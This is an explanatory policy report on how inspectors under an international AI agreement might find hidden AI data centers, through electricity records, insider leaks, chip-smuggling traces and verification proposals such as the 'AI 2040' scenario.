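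If the measured sample were typical, the country would have about 3,700 such buildings, not 8. Inspectors could visit that many, so the method would work with either figure, but the false-alarm rate is much less certain than it appears from the model. Both figures exclude buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts, the range that would include a 16-chip site with its own meter.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about electricity data, arguing that even a constant load of 100 kilowatts would blend in with those of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Parshall's argument is stronger for the United States, where fewer than a million commercial buildings average even 25 kilowatts and few of those run at a constant load. But a constant load does not identify an AI data center, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges also run day and night. Someone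 would still have to visit the site.

Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what a 16-chip site would use. In 2018 a utility in Washington State found cryptocurrency mines in homes by watching for sustained rises in consumption. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each of their sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, traced the difference, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. That method would not find a data center that pays for its electricity, because none would be missing.

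A small site that shares a meter with a much larger customer is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the customer must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, since a smaller one would notice or show the change. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to conceal 16 chips in this way. The data cannot tell inspectors which of them to visit, but it does limit how many they would have to visit at random. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two years, a developer would need 131 such sites. If inspectors visit n of the 235,000, the chance that they miss every one is about:

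(1 − n/235,000)¹³¹

That falls to 5 percent when n is about 5,300, or some 2,650 inspections a year. Larger training runs need more sites, which makes at least one of them easier to find:

| Training run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. In Parshall's worst case for the inspectors, the three figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. All these figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors found them only half the time, they would need roughly twice as many visits. Parshall states that AI wrote the appendices and most of the footnotes, which hold many of the technical details. Other researchers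 should check those sections before anyone designs an inspection system around them.

The method has two larger limits. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, and assumes that inspectors can trust the meter data. Trusting the data is reasonable if an American company is hiding chips from the American government. It is much less reasonable if a government is hiding its own data center, because that government may control the utility that supplies the records. The ten nuclear sites compared earlier all belonged to governments.

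## What insiders could reveal about a hidden AI data center

A government could disguise a data center's cooling equipment and control the utility that holds its electricity records, but it would still need people to build the data center, power it, install its chips and use it. Any of them could become a human source. How much they could reveal would depend on their jobs, and those who know the most may not know where the building is.

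### Who would know

| Insider | Could report | Might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The location, the size of the halls, the pipes and cables going in | What the building is for |
| Power engineer | How much electricity the site uses, and since when | Whether the load is AI or a cryptocurrency mine |
| Chip supplier or smuggler | The type and number of chips, and the first delivery address | Where the chips end up |
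| Technician | How many racks there are and which chips they hold | What the chips are computing |
| Researcher | What the AI is for and how capable it is | Where the chips are |
| Senior official | The purpose, the budget and the decision to hide it | Technical details |

The main difference from a nuclear program is that a researcher may not know where the site is. An engineer who worked on the separators at Tarmiya had to go there, while an AI researcher can use chips hundreds of kilometres away over a network and never learn the address. If she defected, she could say that her government was training a model on 50,000 undeclared chips. That would be an excellent cue, but searchers would still need a builder, a shipping record or a satellite picture to find the building.

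A large data center has fewer staff than most nuclear programs. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Iraq's program employed up to 27,000. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, one of the largest AI data centers, had more than 3,000 construction workers at the peak and that the first data center there would need about 500 permanent staff. South Africa's weapons program never had that many people at once. But a hidden 10-megawatt site would be a small fraction of Fairwater's size and might run with a few dozen people, plus researchers elsewhere.

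Screening staff does not reliably keep spies out. The FBI checked the background of everyone on the Manhattan Project, and FAS describes counterintelligence agents who posed as electricians, gamblers and, for more than two years, a hotel clerk. Several Soviet spies got in anyway. They reported to Moscow, not the public, so other outsiders would have learned nothing from that leak.

### The chance that somebody talks

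Suppose that each of N insiders has a chance p of leaking in a given year, and that each decides independently. One insider stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1 percent, the chance of a leak within a year is 63 percent with 1,000 insiders and 5 percent with 50. Over ten years, the chance with 50 insiders rises to 39 percent. The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and Iraq suggests that it can be much too high.

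Suppose that only 1,000 of Iraq's thousands of staff understood the enrichment work during the nine years from 1982 to 1990. If each had a 0.1 percent chance (p) of talking in any given year, the chance that all of them stayed silent is 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 8,000. Yet the first insider known to have told American officials about the calutrons did so in 1991. For nine years of silence to have an even chance, p would have to be about one in 13,000.

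A lower p is only part of the explanation, because the staff did not decide independently. They feared the same police, and many had families in the country whom the government could punish. Suppose ten countries each have a secret site. In nine of them nobody dares to talk, and in the tenth each insider has a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, so the average is still 0.1 percent. If each site has 1,000 insiders, the chance that a site picked at random leaks within a year is about 10 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would be if every insider had the average chance. Increasing the staff from 50 to 1,000 raises the chance only from 4 percent to about 10, and adding more people could not raise it further, because the other nine sites never leak.

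A war or a change of government can also free all the insiders at a site from a shared fear at once. The Iraqi engineer fled within months of his country's defeat. Searchers may therefore hear from no one at a site for years and then hear from several people after such an event.

A leak must also reach someone who understands and believes it. If only one leak in five does, the 63 percent chance from the simple formula falls to 18 percent. American officials missed an early clue about Dimona and set aside a correct warning about South Africa's bomb. Reports about AI may be even easier to overlook. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), a former CIA officer now at the research organization RAND warns that an officer without training may hear valuable technical information and fail to recognize it. He wants officers in every specialty to learn the basic vocabulary of AI.

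### Following the chips

Insiders in the chip trade have already talked to reporters about smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have made a business of evading the restrictions. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen describes how journalists at *The Information* interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in 2024, who gave evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100 chips. Chinese sellers told reporters that they used shell companies abroad and labelled shipments as tea or toys.

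Chip smugglers are traders in several countries, and some benefit from advertising what they can supply. A government would find it harder to silence them than its own engineers. But a smuggler who explains how the trade works may not reveal, or even know, where the chips went.

Paper records can fill some of the gaps without an informant. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Her organization, C4ADS, also used the records to map the ownership of an importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth of chips.

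Some planners would rather track chips than hunt for buildings, because a data center can occupy almost any large building, while only a few specialized factories can make advanced chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests tracing older chips through customer records. A count of missing chips would also put an upper limit on how large a hidden site could be, which a search of buildings cannot do.

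The present system is far from that ideal, as smuggling shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's AI computing, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so if the middle estimate is right, the public evidence covers less than half of the smuggled computing.

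China does not necessarily have hundreds of thousands of chips in secret buildings, because a smuggled chip may run in an ordinary commercial data center that is visible from above. But the seller's records stop at a false customer, so an inspector who relied on them would lose track of the chip. Under an agreement, inspectors would have access to the factories and could question buyers, which should make new diversions harder. These powers would not recover the records of chips that smugglers had already moved.

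### Human sources in verification plans

Proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI differ in how much they rely on people. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten methods. They grouped whistleblowers with remote sensing and energy monitoring, as methods that require the suspected country to grant little or no access. Baker and colleagues later relied more on people, proposing six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on personnel, for example through whistleblower programs. The other three use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them.

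Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they conclude that existing equipment, or small additions to it, would be enough to verify some agreements even if states tried to cheat.

The layers that depend on people matter more for finding a hidden data center than their number on the list suggests. A monitoring device can check only the chips it is attached to, and inspectors can visit only buildings they know about, but a worker could tell them about a building they don't know about. However, if a government relied on whistleblowers alone, its success would depend on the value of p, which nobody knows.

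### The covert project in "Plan A"

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes an estimate of how much computing a state could hide. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers, which each side can audit.

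In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the effort began a year before the deal and that the United States carried out its side of the plan well. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The middle estimate was 1.5 million when the scenario came out, not counting the chance that someone finds the project later.

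In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 chips. The group argues that this is too few to be decisive, because computing power drives progress in AI and the open projects have some 200 times as much of it for research. The group also wants the open projects to advance mainly by adding chips rather than finding better algorithms, because a spy can steal an algorithm for the hidden project much more easily than several million chips.

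Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, uses a slightly more pessimistic figure. He says inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that, by the group's calculation, a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox say in their summary of the plan that about 99 percent of the relevant computing sits in large data centers that states could declare.

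A project of this size would be hard to hide from both satellites and insiders, because splitting it into sites small enough to escape satellites means trusting more people. At the power use of xAI's second Colossus data center, 500,000 H100-equivalents need about 425 megawatts, which would make a single site conspicuous. To keep each site under the roughly 10-megawatt limit for satellites, the government would have to divide the chips among about 43 sites. If each had 50 insiders, 2,150 people would know about at least one site, and the simple formula with p at 0.1 percent gives an 88 percent chance of a leak in a year. The true chance is probably lower, for the reasons seen in Iraq, and more efficient chips would need fewer sites.

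The group thinks others would very likely detect a covert project of this size, but it is less sure of this than of its other conclusions. It expects better tools, including reliable lie detectors, to remove this doubt by 2040. With such a device, inspectors could ask officials whether they knew of a hidden site. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to be less accurate in the field. Even at 98 percent accuracy, with equal error rates for liars and truthful people, it would misclassify about 20 of every 1,000 honest officials as liars. Inspectors could use it to decide whom to question further, but not to prove a violation.

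All these numbers are rough. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, writes in *Plan A* that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The estimate also depends on a deal that may never happen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, casts doubt on whether China would expect to fall far enough behind to accept such intrusive terms. Without the deal, there would be no joint audits of factories, and the 98.5 percent estimate would not apply.

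The same critic objects that the plan has no way to settle disputes except for each side to threaten to destroy the other's computing. During the Cold War, radar could show that a country had launched missiles. In an AI dispute, governments might have only the opinions of experts who disagree. The objection is especially serious for human sources, because an accused government can always say an informant is lying. One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation.

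Better algorithms could also make a small hidden project more dangerous. Alexander accepts that once researchers can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, no agreement of this kind will work, because anyone could hide enough chips. The plan is meant to slow such advances, but nobody can say how much time that would gain.

Cheating at declared data centers may be a bigger problem than secret data centers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by purpose, so that auditors can check how much goes to making AI more capable. They think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error in that measurement to about 6 percent even if companies tried to deceive them. If an error of that size applied to all declared computing, it would be more than four times the upper limit of the covert-project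 estimate. The companies' own engineers would be best placed to expose false logs, and they would not need to know of any secret building to do so.

### Whether AI makes informants more valuable

Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important, for three reasons. First, AI makes satellite pictures and other technical intelligence cheap for everyone, so a country can gain an edge only from what its rivals cannot buy. Second, AI can flood other intelligence channels with false information. He imagines a government that hides its real telephone calls among ten times as many fakes, so that an eavesdropper who hears them all needs an insider to tell which are real. Third, if AI makes electronic messages easy to fake or intercept, old methods such as leaving a package in an agreed hiding place will be safer.

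His point about false information applies best to a hidden data center. A government could easily generate fake orders, emails and calls about a dozen sites that do not exist. The argument about a competitive edge matters less, because inspectors want to know whether a site exists, and cheap satellite pictures help them even if every other country has the same ones.

Mulligan also thinks people who work on AI may have unusual reasons to talk, because many have doubts about their work and some worry more about AI escaping human control than about which country leads. There is some public evidence of such worries. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. But signing an open letter is far less dangerous than telling a foreign government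 about a secret site, so the letter is weak evidence of how many would do that.

AI also makes spying harder. Cameras, face recognition and small drones could track every suspected intelligence officer, and software could search years of recordings for the moment an officer and an informant passed each other. An insider willing to report might then have no safe way to do it.

Mulligan warns that language models also help fabricators, who can use them to invent plausible names, documents and photographs. This once took unusual talent or the help of an intelligence agency. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a hidden site, and that a real site would produce one true report a year on average. If fabricators also supply one false report a year, about 1 report in 21 is true. If AI lets them supply ten, about 1 in 200 is true. Investigators would have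 to check many more reports to find the real one, and the exiles' stories about Iraq in 2002 show what can happen when they believe false reports.

The main counterargument is that automation leaves fewer people to recruit as sources. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI performs more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If that happens, a covert project could do without most of its researchers, who know what the computing is for. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* raises a similar concern about seizures of power, which once needed the cooperation of many people whom AI might replace. Builders and electricians would be harder to replace, at least until robots improve, but they know less about the project's purpose.

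Mulligan concedes that human intelligence as a whole is worth less when fewer people have access to secrets, but argues that value depends on the next report, and that one report from a rare insider may be decisive. He is probably right about that, but having fewer insiders also makes a report less likely. If automation reduced their number from 1,000 to 50, each report might be worth more, but the chance of getting one within a year would fall from 63 percent to 5 percent under the simple formula. An inspectorate that planned to rely on human sources would be worse off.

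### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws are meant to raise p by making it safer to talk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. That same month, IFP recommended that the US Congress legislate whistleblower protections for AI.

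These laws are of little use against a secret state project. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. American intelligence staff can take concerns to an inspector general or to Congress, but that right does not extend to telling foreign inspectors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes requiring an AI project run by the US government to report at regular intervals and whenever computing passes certain thresholds. Such reports could keep senior officials informed of dangers, but in a covert project those officials would be hiding the site.

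Insiders also risk much more than their jobs. Mulligan notes that espionage is a crime almost everywhere and that imprisonment is the mildest outcome for an agent who gets caught. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the plant. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

An international agreement could offer insiders more than national law does. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people outside the country and to help their families leave with them. A similar right in an AI agreement would address the fear for relatives that helped keep Iraq's engineers quiet. An insider would still have to reach the inspectors, or be on their list of people to interview, before the government found out.
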